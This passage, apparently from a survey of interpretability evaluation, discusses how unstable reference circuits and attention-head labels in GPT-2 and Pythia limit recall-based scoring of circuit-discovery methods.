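Weighting also makes a score less sensitive to components that barely pass a significance test. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports that the results of a patching experiment depend on which prompts supply the replacement activations. Four random pairings of prompts gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components out of 42, but only 14 were significant in all four. Of the 12 that were significant in only some pairings, ten were individual heads with very small effects. An unweighted score would give each of these heads as much weight as the most important component,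 while a weighted score would give them almost none.

### Unstable references

Low recall can also mean that a method found a different circuit that works just as well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 and penalised the search for reusing edges it had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence when run alone. They shared only 96 edges. If either were the reference, the other's recall would be 7% or 8%.

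This result is about edges, and circuits with different edges can still share many heads. It also concerns circuits running alone, not the intact model. But it is a good reason not to treat low edge recall as proof of failure.

Searches can also find different circuits when they don't penalize overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the same search three times on a copying task, using different samples of prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own. They suggest keeping the edges that most runs select, which would also make a more stable reference circuit.

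Bayat Makou and colleagues also labelled the 1,088 attention heads in five Pythia models, using fixed rules. A "previous-token" head, for example, had to give the preceding token at least 0.20 of its attention on average, and this score had to stand out clearly from its scores for other roles. The labels agreed across samples for 77% to 87% of heads. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. Two definitions of an induction head, one based on attention to the earlier copy of the current token and the other on attention to the token after that copy, gave the same labels for 86.9% of heads.

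Claims about groups of heads were more robust. In every model and at every threshold, heads that attend mostly to the first token were under-represented in the part of the circuit common to all conditions.

High overall stability can also hide unstable labels. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) classifies heads by the shape of their attention patterns rather than by their roles. For 91% to 95% of heads, the most frequent label was the same at two text lengths. But most heads were labeled "arrowhead" at both lengths, and among the rest, only 70% to 77% kept the same most frequent label.

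Unstable labels limit the score that even a perfect method can reach. Suppose each sample of prompts gives the true label for 90% of heads, and that errors in different samples are independent and never produce the same wrong label. Two samples would then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of heads, so a method that copied the first sample's labels would score 0.81 against the second. A method that always gave the true label would score 0.90 against either sample. Errors that recur in every sample would lower a perfect method's score without lowering the agreement between samples, so agreement alone can't show how high a perfect method could score.

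Even the IOI labels are not entirely stable. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recalculated the scores for duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small and replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5, which scored highest. With only this change to the reference, a method that reproduced the published circuit exactly would find 25 of the 26 heads and include one incorrect head. Methods A and B differ by one correct label, so a single revision to the reference could change their order on the joint share.
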